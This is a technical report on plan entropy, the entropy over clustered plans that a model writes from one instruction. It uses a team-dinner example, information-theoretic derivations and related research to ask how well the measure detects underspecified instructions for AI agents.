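# Conditional entropy of plans as a measure of how underspecified an instruction is

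## What plan entropy is meant to measure

An AI agent is a language model that receives a task in ordinary language, works out a course of action and carries it out, for instance by writing code or operating other software. The *instruction* is the text in which a person states the task. People write short instructions that leave a good deal unsaid, so the agent has to fill in the rest, sometimes with something the person did not want. Plan entropy is a proposed measure of how much an instruction leaves open. It is calculated by having a model write many plans from one instruction, grouping those that amount to the same plan, and computing how widely the plans spread over the groups.

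Take the instruction "Book the team a dinner on Friday". Suppose an office manager types it, and the model behind the agent writes ten plans, each from scratch. A *plan* is a description, in free text, code or tool calls, of what the agent will do to carry out the instruction. Five of the ten book a restaurant, three order catering to the office, and two poll the team first. No two plans use quite the same words, but within each group the differences don't matter, so each group counts as one *cluster*. (Sorting real plans into clusters takes an algorithm and some judgement, and the entropy depends on both.)

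| Cluster | Plans | Share p | log₂(1/p) | p × log₂(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a restaurant | 5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Order catering | 3 | 0.3 | 1.737 | 0.521 |
| Poll the team first | 2 | 0.2 | 2.322 | 0.464 |

The fourth column shows how surprising a plan drawn from that cluster is. A cluster with a share of one half scores 1 bit, the same as the result of a coin toss, and rarer clusters score more. Entropy is the average surprise, with each cluster weighted by its share, which gives 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485, or 1.49 bits.

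If the manager instead writes "Book a table for eight at Da Marco, 7 p.m. on Friday", all ten plans book that table. They form one cluster with a share of 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the plan entropy is 0 bits.

In symbols, with i for the instruction, P for the plan and c for a cluster:

H(P|i) = −Σ p(c|i) log₂ p(c|i)

The sum runs over the clusters, and p(c|i) is the probability that the model, given instruction i, produces a plan in cluster c. The shares in the table estimate those probabilities from ten samples.

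The formula comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon wanted to measure how much choice a set of probabilities involves, and set three conditions. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. When outcomes are equally likely, it should increase with their number. And if a choice is split into two successive choices, the total should be the entropy of the first plus that of the second, weighted by how often the second comes up. Only −Σ p log p, up to a choice of unit, meets all three conditions. It is zero only when one outcome is certain, and for n outcomes it has a maximum of log n, when all are equally likely. Three clusters can therefore give at most 1.58 bits, and the entropy for the dinner instruction is close to that.

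Shannon's last condition lets us split the 1.49 bits into two parts. The first is whether the model polls the team (2 plans in 10) or goes ahead without asking (8 in 10), which contributes about 0.72 bits. The second is whether it picks a restaurant or catering in the eight plans where it goes ahead, which contributes about 0.76. So nearly half of the measured entropy comes from whether the model asks anybody. This is slightly awkward, because the measure counts asking as a plan like any other. If all ten plans had been to poll the team, plan entropy would be 0, even though the instruction would be just as vague.

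### One instruction or an average over many

H(P|i) is easy to confuse with *conditional entropy* as Shannon defined it, which is an average. In the modern notation used in *Definition: Conditional entropy* (Soch, 2020), H(Y|X) is the average of the entropies of Y for each particular value of X, weighted by the probability of that value. Applied to plans, H(P|I) with a capital I averages over all the instructions an agent might get. If half of the manager's instructions are like the vague dinner request and half are like the precise one, H(P|I) is half of 1.49 plus half of 0, or about 0.74 bits. This number describes the manager's instructions as a whole and is not the entropy for either kind of instruction.

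Judging whether a particular instruction leaves too much open requires H(P|i), with a small i, rather than the average over instructions, H(P|I). A single instruction can increase uncertainty about the plan, even though Shannon showed that knowing X never increases the uncertainty about Y on average. Suppose nine requests in ten always lead to a restaurant booking, while the tenth ("Sort out food for Friday") leads to a restaurant half the time and catering the other half. Restaurants then make up 95% of all plans, so the entropy before reading the instruction is 0.29 bits. Reading it lowers the entropy to 0.1 bits on average, but for the tenth request the entropy rises to 1 bit.

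*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses "conditional entropy" for H(Y|x), the entropy of a model's output given one input x. In work on language models, the conditional entropy of an output usually means this single-input quantity, and plan entropy in this report always does.

### Underspecification, ambiguous wording and free choice of means

Plans can spread out for quite different reasons, and everyday speech calls most of them "ambiguity".

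The dinner request is *underspecified*, meaning that it omits information needed to settle what its author wants. The manager may have meant a meal out or a meal in the office, and rereading the request won't reveal which. Each goal the author could have meant is a *reading* of the instruction. Underspecification is a relation between the text and what its author wants, so the text alone may show no sign of it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of agent tasks with information deliberately removed, includes an example. Removing the ages from a request to find all users between 18 and 34 leaves a request to find all users, which is a complete task but not the one the author intended.

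An instruction's wording is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Book dinner for the team with the new clients" can ask for a dinner that the clients attend or a dinner for the team that looks after them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes call "Jane's sister will come to visit" ambiguous when Jane has several sisters, but that theorists in many fields find it useful to separate ambiguity from underspecification and vagueness. The sentence about Jane's sister has one meaning but leaves out which sister will visit.

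Plans can also differ because of *free choice of means*, where the goal is clear and several plans would serve it equally well. The agent can book the table at Da Marco by phone or through the restaurant's website, and the manager does not care which. If five plans use the phone, five use the website, and the clustering treats these as different plans, the entropy of the precise instruction rises from 0 to 1 bit even though nothing was missing from the instruction.

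Different sources of variation among plans can yield the same number of bits, so a high value alone is not enough reason to ask a clarifying question. Grouping plans into coarser clusters can remove some of the entropy that comes from free choice of means, but it may also merge plans whose differences matter to the instruction's author.

Pu and colleagues call a request semantically ambiguous if it has several valid interpretations, each leading to a complete answer, and underspecified only if it lacks critical information and cannot be solved without it. Under the broader definition above, the dinner request is underspecified even if the agent happens to guess right. Their categories of missing information are still useful. A request may leave out details of the goal ("Write the summary", with no word on the audience or length), a constraint ("Book a reasonable flight", with no budget),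 an input ("Use the latest dataset", with no location) or the context ("Send the report to the team", when there are several teams). The dinner request has at least two of these kinds of gap, since it gives neither a budget nor a list of who is on the team.

### Where the measure comes from

The term "plan entropy" is older than language-model agents. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, an essay adapted from a 1996 book chapter, treats uncertainty about an agent's intentions in the same way as uncertainty about the state of the world. In this theory, a strategy is a rule that picks an option for every state of information the agent could be in. An observer who does not know which strategy guides the agent can represent that ignorance as a set S of strategies, which shrinks as the observer learns about the agent's intentions. Werner gives each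 strategy π a probability p(π), defines H(S) = −Σ p(π) log p(π), and calls this quantity "control entropy" or "plan entropy".

Werner was interested in organisations, specifically in how much uncertainty there is about who will do what in a group of agents, and how far one agent's plans determine another's. The essay's conditional entropy therefore averages one agent's entropy over the other agent's strategies, as Shannon's does, and does not involve a user's instruction. A strategy is also much more complete than a plan a language model writes. "Book a restaurant" leaves open what happens if every restaurant is full, so in Werner's terms it corresponds to a whole set of strategies. The essay presents its definitions as preliminary steps and gives no procedure for estimating the probabilities.

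That procedure came from research on wrong answers. Kuhn and colleagues wanted to know when to trust a language model's answer to a question. The entropy of the model's output is a flawed measure for this because it counts different wordings of the same answer as different outcomes. In their example, a model asked "What is the capital of France?" answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy over word sequences is 1.36 bits, but merging the two answers that mean Paris lowers it to 0.47 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.94 and 0.33.) They named the second quantity *semantic entropy*, the entropy over groups of outputs with the same meaning.

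The test of semantic entropy was whether it predicted a model's mistakes. A model with 30 billion parameters answered each question ten times. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ten answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model got the question right and 3.89 when it got it wrong. For a randomly chosen pair of one correctly and one wrongly answered question, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the figure was 77%.

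Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the method to sentence-length answers and newer models. They use it to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a rerun with a different random seed may give a different one. Their simplest variant takes each cluster's probability to be its share of the samples, as in the dinner table. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

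Most trivia questions have one right answer, so if a model's answers scatter, the likely cause is a gap in its knowledge. Later researchers used the same calculation to detect ambiguity in the request. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier programming system, ClarifyGPT, that samples several programs and classifies the requirement as ambiguous if they fall into more than one cluster of behaviour, which means semantic entropy is above zero. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) puts a user's query to several different models and treats an entropy of 0.45 or more over the clustered answers as a first sign that the query needs a clarifying question. Other systems measure uncertainty about the user's intent more directly. According to *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), CLARA generates several clarifications of an input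 and uses their diversity as the signal, while INTENT-SIM estimates entropy over simulated user intents.

In Kuhn's experiments, high entropy was evidence about the model, and the researchers could check it against an answer key. When entropy is used to measure an instruction, a high value is supposed to be evidence about the text, although every sample still comes from the model.

### Underspecification as its own kind of uncertainty

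Machine learning traditionally divides uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data, so more training cannot remove it. Uncertainty about the manager's missing budget is hard to classify. It seems aleatoric because the request omits the budget and even a perfect model could not infer it, but the agent could reduce the uncertainty by asking.

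Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in their position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the split between reducible (epistemic) and irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty fails for agents. Whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on whether the agent can ask the user another question, and that can change from one turn to the next. They add that the split was already questionable because definitions of epistemic uncertainty in current use can contradict each other. For example, if a learner has narrowed the probability of an event to either 0 or 1, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement between the remaining candidates, but almost zero when defined as the number of candidates left.

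So they want a separate category for requests that do not contain enough, and they divide it in two. In task-underspecification it is unclear what the person wants done. In context-underspecification the task is clear but a necessary fact is missing: "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. They cite a finding by Min and colleagues (2020) that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, are ambiguous in this sort of way. For the task form they write

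P(y|x) = ∫ P(y|t) P(t|x) dt

where x is the conversation so far, y the next piece of output and t a task the user might have in mind. Part of the spread in the output comes from not knowing t, and part would remain even if t were known.

Separating the parts is useful in practice because each calls for a different response. An agent that does not know what the user wants should ask. One that lacks a fact about the world can look it up, and one that is undecided between two phrasings need do nothing. Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that more knowledge will not resolve underspecification, because it arises when the user writes the request. A model that could answer every fully stated question would still have to find out which question the user meant.

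They concede that the old categories remain useful elsewhere, for example in deciding which examples to train on. Their argument seems right about requests, but it does not imply that the missing information will show up as spread in a model's output. They list several poor strategies, including one where an agent fills the gaps from its own priors and gives an answer that silently depends on them. If the agent fills the gaps the same way every time, its output will have no spread to measure.

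### The trouble with zero

Suppose another model gets "Book the team a dinner on Friday" and writes ten plans, all for a table for six at an Italian restaurant at 7 p.m. Plan entropy is 0, the same as for the instruction that named Da Marco, but here the manager didn't specify the restaurant, time or headcount. Those details came from the *model prior*, the probability the model assigns to each plan before taking the instruction's wording into account.

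Real models can settle on one reading of an ambiguous instruction. Jia and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-V3 a programming requirement to delete "repeating" connections in a graph. That could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the rest. All 20 programs they sampled kept the first copy. The requirement came with a worked example that showed the opposite reading, and every program failed it. ClarifyGPT's rule would classify this requirement as unambiguous.

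Consistent answers to underspecified instructions are not rare. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that, on underspecified versions of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, ten sampled programs behaved indistinguishably on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version. Yang and colleagues found that some open-ended queries also got consistent answers despite lacking essential information, so they added a second model to judge the text of the query directly.

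When ten plans agree, then, is it because the instruction was clear, or because the model had a strong default?

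## What the mathematics can and cannot separate

Two short derivations show which situations can have the same plan entropy. The first separates doubt about what the instruction's author meant from free choice among ways of doing it. The second separates the effect of the instruction from that of the model prior. Both are exact, but each needs a quantity that sampled plans alone do not provide.

### Doubt about the goal and free choice of means

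Let G be the reading of the instruction, and give each reading a probability. Shannon's condition on successive choices then gives the entropy of reading and plan together in two ways:

H(P,G|i) = H(G|i) + H(P|G,i)

H(P,G|i) = H(P|i) + H(G|P,i)

The top line corresponds to choosing a reading and then a plan that suits it, the bottom line to seeing a plan and then guessing the reading behind it. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

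H(P|i) = H(G|i) − H(G|P,i) + H(P|G,i)

The difference between the first two terms on the right is how much a plan reveals about the reading. Its name is *mutual information*, written I(P;G|i), so

H(P|i) = I(P;G|i) + H(P|G,i)

The last term is the average entropy of the plan once the reading is known. If all plans for a given reading serve it equally well, this entropy reflects only the free choice among them.

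Suppose a manager writes "Book the team a dinner on Friday", which could equally likely mean a meal out or a meal in the office. For a meal out, the model picks Da Marco or a Thai restaurant equally often, and for a meal in the office, it picks one of two caterers equally often. Each of the four plans has a probability of one quarter, so plan entropy is 2 bits. Once the reading is known, two equally likely plans remain, which accounts for 1 bit. The other bit is uncertainty about the reading. Now suppose the manager writes "Book the team a table at any of our four usual restaurants", and the model picks each restaurant equally often. Plan entropy is still 2 bits, but the goal is clear, so none of it is uncertainty about the reading. An agent that asks a question whenever plan entropy exceeds 1.5 bits would interrupt the manager in both cases, even though it would have nothing useful to ask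 in the second.

| Situation | Plan entropy | Part about the reading | Part left for a known reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings, two separate plans each | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One clear goal, four equally good plans | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Two readings that share one plan | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Two readings, one plan for both | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

For the case with a shared plan, suppose the manager wants either somewhere good or somewhere close. The Thai restaurant is good but far, a pizzeria is close but poor, and Da Marco is both good and close. A model that picks evenly among the suitable places for each reading books Da Marco half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. An agent that always booked Da Marco would satisfy the manager either way. Its plan entropy would be 0 because it chose a plan that suits both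 readings, not because it had a strong default.

In the last row the ambiguity is harmless. "Book a big table at Da Marco" might mean a table for eight or a table for ten, but the restaurant's only big table seats twelve. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about the reading, but both readings lead to the same plan. Zero is a sensible value here, since asking the manager which reading was meant would not change the booking.

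Even when the readings lead to different plans, the number of bits does not measure how much the choice between them matters. One bit of uncertainty about still or sparkling water counts the same as one bit about whether to cancel the dinner. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore have an agent decide whether to ask by weighing how much it expects the answer to improve the outcome against the effort required of the user.

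*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same identity to the next action of an agent that uses software tools. A model independently proposes several interpretations of the user's goal and predicts the agent's next action under each one. The part of the entropy that comes from the reading is then the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each interpretation's distribution and the mixture of them all. This divergence is an average of log ratios between two sets of probabilities. In the two-by-two dinner case, each reading gives each of its own two plans a probability of one half, while the mixture gives each plan one quarter. The ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, which is the 1 bit found above. If all interpretations lead to the same distribution over actions, the ratios are 1 and the term is zero.

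Their agent asks the user when this term is high. When it is low but the remainder is high, the agent looks something up, because Li and colleagues treat the remainder as a sign of missing facts about the world, such as whether a flight has seats. That is often reasonable. In 19,022 events from a set of simulated customer-service tasks, they found that 89.1% concerned information about the world and only 10.9% information from the user. But free choice of means sits in the same remainder. An agent torn between the phone and the website would go looking for evidence that doesn't exist. Separating the two takes another round of the same algebra, with W for the facts the agent could look up:

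H(P|G,i) = I(P;W|G,i) + H(P|G,W,i)

The entropy of a robot's plans can be high because it has several acceptable ways to act, even when the goal is settled. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) describes a robot that has to put two moka pots on a stove. It can start with either pot and approach it in several ways, so the entropy of its sampled movements rose well above that of other tasks. A measure of uncertainty around the one movement the robot had selected rose only modestly. When the robot used this second measure to set how often it replanned, it made 14.7% fewer planning decisions and its success rate stayed at 75%. That is a single task, but the extra entropy doesn't seem to have reflected missing information that the robot needed.

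The formula also does not guarantee that the plans in the remainder are good. A model that knows the goal and books a closed restaurant half the time also has 1 bit of remainder. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that high entropy at a single step can be harmless variety among valid actions, and that an agent can be confidently wrong at a step with low entropy. Asking the model for one confidence score instead does not help. Matsnev (2026) observes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that a shopping agent may have low confidence because many products look alike or because "find me a shirt" gives no size or colour.

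The more serious difficulty is that the readings are the model's guesses. In Li's system, too, the model never sees the user's actual goal. Neither term can be negative, so if the plan entropy is 0, both terms are 0. If the model always books an Italian restaurant, the term for the reading is therefore 0, however many things the manager could have meant.

A researcher can get a different result by supplying the readings separately. Suppose the same model also mentions a meal in the office when asked what the manager might have meant, and orders catering when given that reading. Averaging over the two readings gives 1 bit, while sampling plans from the bare instruction gives 0. Both calculations are correct, but they describe different distributions. This gap seems to occur in practice. *What Is a Clarification?*, by Tang, Tomov and colleagues, cites a 2026 finding by Su and Cardie that models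 often recognise a question as ambiguous when asked to check, but simply answer it in ordinary use.

### What the instruction adds to the prior

The probability of a plan and an instruction occurring together is p(i|P)p(P), and it is also p(P|i)p(i). Equating the two gives Bayes' rule:

p(P|i) = p(i|P) p(P) / p(i)

Here p(P) is the model prior, and p(i|P) is the probability that someone who wanted plan P would write instruction i. The denominator is the same for every plan, so p(P|i) is proportional to p(i|P)p(P). With only two plans, the odds after reading the instruction are the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is p(i|P) for one plan divided by p(i|P) for the other.

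Suppose the two plans are a restaurant and catering. One model has a prior of 98:2 in favour of restaurants and receives an instruction that people would write equally often for either plan, so the odds stay at 98:2. Another model starts at even odds but receives an instruction that people who want a restaurant are 49 times as likely to write as people who want catering. It also ends at 98:2, so plan entropy is 0.14 bits in both cases.

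What differs is the *information gain*, which is how far the instruction moves the plan distribution away from the prior:

Information gain = Σ p(P|i) log₂ [p(P|i) / p(P)]

For the first model, every ratio is 1, so the gain is 0. For the second model, the gain is 0.98 × log₂(0.98/0.5) + 0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.5), or 0.86 bits.

| Prior, restaurant : catering | Likelihood ratio | After the instruction | Plan entropy | Information gain |
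|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 : 2 | 1 : 1 | 98 : 2 | 0.14 bits | 0 bits |
| 50 : 50 | 49 : 1 | 98 : 2 | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |
| 87.5 : 12.5 | 7 : 1 | 98 : 2 | 0.14 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 98 : 2 | 1 : 2,401 | 2 : 98 | 0.14 bits | 5.39 bits |
| 98 : 2 | 49 : 1 | 99.96 : 0.04 | 0.005 bits | 0.03 bits |

Someone who sees only the plans can estimate the odds after the instruction, but not the prior odds and likelihood ratio that were multiplied to produce them. Odds of 49 to 1 could come from prior odds of 49 and a likelihood ratio of 1, from 1 and 49, from 7 and 7, or from any other pair with the same product. Plan entropy alone therefore cannot show whether the instruction or the prior determined the plan. Drawing more samples does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the product.

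The row where the instruction overturns the prior shows why information gain has to be a divergence rather than a fall in entropy. A strong expectation of a restaurant turns into an equally strong expectation of catering. Entropy stays at 0.14 bits, but the gain is 5.39 bits because the instruction has almost completely changed the expected plan.

The last row shows a limit of information gain. The manager plainly asks for a restaurant, with the same likelihood ratio of 49 as before, but the gain is only 0.03 bits because the model would have booked one anyway. Information gain measures how much the instruction changed the model's plans, and a perfectly clear request for what the model already expected changes them very little. Low gain alongside low entropy is a reason to suspect that the low entropy comes mostly from the prior, but it doesn't prove that the text was vague. Showing that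 requires the likelihood ratio.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for a single text. It subtracts log p(y), the log probability of the output without the human's input, from log p(y|x), its log probability with that input. Information gain is the average of this difference over the outputs a model would produce. The paper divides the difference by the total information in the output, −log p(y), to get the share that came from the human. In its experiments, this share was generally highest when a model polished a human's text, and fell as the human supplied only a summary, a title or a subject. The measure was meant for questions of authorship, but this ordering is also what we would hope to see as instructions become less detailed.

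An ordinary language model writes plans directly from the instruction, without multiplying a prior by a likelihood, so a researcher has to estimate the prior separately and decide what counts as having no instruction. Some systems keep the two factors separate. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant in which a language model scores how likely a person would be to say what they said, and a separate planner infers goals from the person's actions. The assistant identified people's goals much more accurately than a system that took instructions literally. This kind of design lets a researcher inspect how much the words contributed.

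The prior also affects the earlier split. If the model assigns 98% probability to a meal out and 2% to a meal in the office, with one plan for each, uncertainty about the reading contributes only 0.14 bits of entropy. This value may be low because the wording strongly suggests a meal out, or because the model's prior strongly favors one.

### Whether ambiguity belongs to the text or the model

One response is that underspecification is still a gap between the text and what the manager wants, and Kirchhof and colleagues argue that training cannot remove this gap. On this view, a model's entropy is a proxy that can overestimate or underestimate the gap.

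To see how large the error could be, suppose a hundred managers sent the dinner request, and 60 wanted a meal out while 40 wanted a meal in the office. The uncertainty about the reading is then 0.97 bits. A model that always books a restaurant has a plan entropy of 0 but disappoints 40 of the managers. Nobody has this distribution for real instructions, and it would vary with the time, the place and the kind of office.

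But each of those managers knows what they want, so the uncertainty belongs to a reader who has only the text, and readers differ. In *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011) treat ambiguity as a joint property of a text and its readers. They asked people with a computing background what the pronouns in software requirements referred to. In a sentence about a program called GRASS and "its" ability to use certain data, 12 of 13 readers took "its" to mean GRASS. In another, about a schema that models the system's behaviour "when it is in manual override mode", 7 readers took "it" to mean the schema and 6 the system's behaviour. The entropies of those splits are 0.39 and 1.00 bits.

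They call an ambiguity innocuous if readers agree on what the text means. The big table at Da Marco is harmless in a different sense, because readers could disagree about the size of the party and still make the same booking. Agreement among readers also doesn't satisfy the first view, because the author may have meant something else.

The study is useful here because it measures entropy across people. One reader who answered the same question 13 times would probably give the same answer each time. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, a handbook on ambiguity, describes "unconscious disambiguation", in which a reader assumes the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one. Sampling one model many times is more like questioning one such reader repeatedly than questioning 13 different readers.

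The rival response, from Tang and colleagues, measures ambiguity relative to a particular model. Their example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They define the *world ambiguity* of a question as the number of correct answers it admits, which is 2 here for every model. Its *model-realizable ambiguity* is the number of those answers that a particular model can give, which is 2 for a model that knows both films and 1 for a model that knows only the later one.

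Their definitions treat two clarified versions of a question as equivalent if they have the same answer, even if their wordings or readings differ, so ambiguity that doesn't affect the answer adds no entropy. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", an existing dataset lists six clarified versions, four with the answer Jim Steinman, who wrote it, and two with Bonnie Tyler, who recorded it. If all six were equally likely, the entropy would be 2.58 bits over versions but 0.92 bits over answers.

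Tang and colleagues identified the model-realizable answers by giving each model the clarified questions. They counted an answer if it was correct and at least nine of the model's ten attempts agreed on it. They compared two Qwen3 models with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on 1,000 ambiguous questions. Larger models could give more of the valid answers, and their counts followed the world counts more closely, but even the strongest model fell well short of the full number. Earlier work had found that existing ambiguity scores, including one that uses entropy over simulated user intents, detected world ambiguity well, but they mostly did little better than chance at detecting whether a question was ambiguous for a given model.

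Tang and colleagues conclude that the model-dependent count should guide behaviour: a model should abstain if it can give no valid answer, answer if it can give one, and ask if it can give several. This is partly reasonable, since a model that knows only one film has no second answer to offer. But someone who asked about the 1967 film still gets the wrong answer, because a model that doesn't know that film treats the question as clear. A model can also ask a useful question without knowing the possible answers, as when an agent asks the manager for a budget. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer.

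The experiments show that the two kinds of ambiguity can differ, but not that either is the true one. World ambiguity is surely the relevant kind for judging an instruction, because the author's wishes do not change when the model does. Model-realizable ambiguity helps explain why low entropy is weak evidence about the text.

Plan entropy would fall short even as a measure of ambiguity for the model. Tang's test shows what a model can answer once someone has supplied the reading, whereas entropy depends on what it answers when no one has. A model that knows both films might still name Scarlett Johansson ten times out of ten, which would give zero entropy despite two realizable answers.

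### How far the clustering objection applies

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) criticize entropy methods more broadly in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a position paper from the ICML machine-learning conference. They argue that the clustering behind semantic entropy shows whether a model's answers agree with one another, but not whether they are right. In an example from their slides, a model answers three times that the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is Canberra, and the consistency makes the wrong answer look trustworthy.

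They add that different measures rank different questions as most uncertain. They compared the 10% of questions in a science set that each measure ranked highest. For semantic entropy and a measure based on a graph of similarities between answers, only about 13% of the questions on either list were on both. For semantic entropy and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, the overlap was 8%. They also argue that because nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be, researchers end up checking these scores against noisy judgements of correctness.

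Much of this carries over to plans. Ten plans that all book an Italian restaurant are like three answers that all say "Sydney". The sampling settings also matter in the same way. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks its most probable next word, so every instruction gets an entropy close to 0.

But the ideal entropy differs between factual questions and ambiguous instructions. Australia has one capital, so a model asked to name it should have an entropy of 0, and any spread is a defect. For the dinner request, a model that reproduced the split among the hundred managers would have an entropy of 0.97 bits, and that spread would be accurate. Tomov and co-authors prove theorems about how uncertainty measures fail when a question has several right answers. Chen and colleagues consider open-ended tasks and reply that people confuse variety in wording with variety in facts.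 A treatment plan may vary in tone, for example, but the dose is either safe or toxic. That argument doesn't apply to the dinner request, because using a restaurant and using a caterer are different plans, and neither is an error until the manager chooses.

The complaint about missing ground truth is also weaker here, because an experimenter can delete a detail from a complete instruction and know exactly what is missing, or ask whoever wrote it what they meant. Such labels still contain errors. When Tang and colleagues checked the existing dataset, they found questions marked as ambiguous that had only one answer as worded, and others whose lists left out valid readings. Researchers can correct these lists, however.

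Chen and colleagues also discuss the defence that uncertainty measures are supposed to capture a model's belief, whether or not it is true. They answer that a safeguard is of little use if it faithfully reports confidence in a falsehood. The defence is weaker still for plans, because a plan is a choice and need not reveal the belief behind it. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the instruction meaning a meal out and 40% to it meaning a meal in the office. If the model cannot ask, its best choice is to book a restaurant every time. Its plan entropy is then 0, although its uncertainty about what the instruction means is 0.97 bits. Plan entropy can therefore miss ambiguity that the model has in some sense detected, which is a worse problem than the objection about internal consistency implies.

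### Plans that people leave open on purpose

People also leave details out deliberately, so missing detail isn't always a fault. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues note that vagueness in a requirement can leave room for later negotiation or avoid fixing a design too early.

Yu and Thompson (2025), in *Adaptive use of vagueness to coordinate joint action*, tested whether people are selective about this. Forty participants played a scavenger hunt on a grid with a partner, and the two had to collect two items in as few steps as possible. For each of 12 grids, participants chose one of two plans to send. Under the specific plan, the participant would take the item closest to them and the partner would take the other. Under the vague plan, each player would take an item that was "reasonably close".

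Participants overwhelmingly sent the specific plan when it gave a good division. When it gave a poor one, they were much more likely to send the vague plan and rely on the partner to see the better division. That reliance seems justified, since participants who had to interpret the vague plan mostly picked the better division whenever there was one. In a second experiment, 199 people chose a plan to recommend to future players, and those who had seen more grids where the specific plan did badly recommended the vague one more often. Neither experiment had a real partner, and participants could not write their own plans or choose to send none. The study therefore shows that people can use vagueness sensibly, but not how often they do so when instructing an agent.

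In Yu and Thompson's model of the vague plan, which fits the arithmetic above, a division is less probable the more steps it takes. With their settings, if both divisions take the same number of steps, the vague plan leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If one takes half as many steps as the other, the shorter has a probability of about 88% and the longer about 12%, so the same words leave 0.53 bits. The sender is relying on the receiver's prior to fill the gap, so low entropy from a strong default is what the sender wanted, provided the default is the one the sender had in mind.

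Deliberate vagueness also changes how the first derivation divides the bits. Suppose two managers send the same dinner request, and the same model splits its plans evenly between a restaurant and catering. The resulting 1 bit is uncertainty about the reading if the manager wants a particular kind of evening and forgot to say so, but free choice of means if the manager is happy with any dinner.

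## Grouping sampled plans and estimating their entropy

The derivations so far took the clusters and their probabilities as given. In practice, we have to choose a rule for when two plans count as the same, then estimate the probabilities from perhaps ten samples. Either step can change the estimated entropy by one bit, as much as an even split between two readings contributes.

### The semantic-entropy algorithm

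The usual starting point is the algorithm that Kuhn and colleagues designed for answers to questions. Applied to plans, it works like this:

1. The model writes several plans from the instruction, each from scratch.
2. A second, smaller model compares the plans in pairs. It reads the instruction with plan A and the instruction with plan B, and classifies the step from A to B as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Then it does the same from B to A.
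3. If both directions come out as entailment, the two plans go into one cluster.
4. Each cluster gets a probability, either by adding up the probabilities the model assigned to the plans in it or by counting them.
5. The entropy formula turns those probabilities into bits.

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Similarly, plan A entails plan B if carrying out A always counts as carrying out B. "Book a table at Da Marco" entails "Book a restaurant", but not the reverse, so the algorithm puts them in separate groups. The classifier must also be given the instruction, because a plan such as "Da Marco at seven" is hard to interpret without it.

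Ten plans make 45 pairs, but the algorithm compares each new plan with only one member of each existing cluster. This assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Judgements of plans can break this rule. Suppose three plans book the same table for 7:00, 7:30 and 8:00, and the judge treats a half-hour difference as unimportant. If the 7:00 plan comes first, the 7:30 plan joins it but the 8:00 plan starts a new cluster, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. If the 7:30 plan comes first, both of the others join it and the entropy is 0.

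Kuhn and colleagues compared their classifier with 300 hand-labelled cases and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even at that accuracy, a few errors can noticeably change the entropy estimate. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) had a person sort short answers by meaning and compared the result with automatic clusters. On questions where the person put every answer in one cluster, a language-model judge still separated 20% of the pairs, and a smaller entailment model separated 11%. With ten answers, 20% of the pairs is nine pairs, which is the number separated when one answer is placed in its own cluster and the other nine stay together. This raises the entropy from 0 to 0.47 bits.

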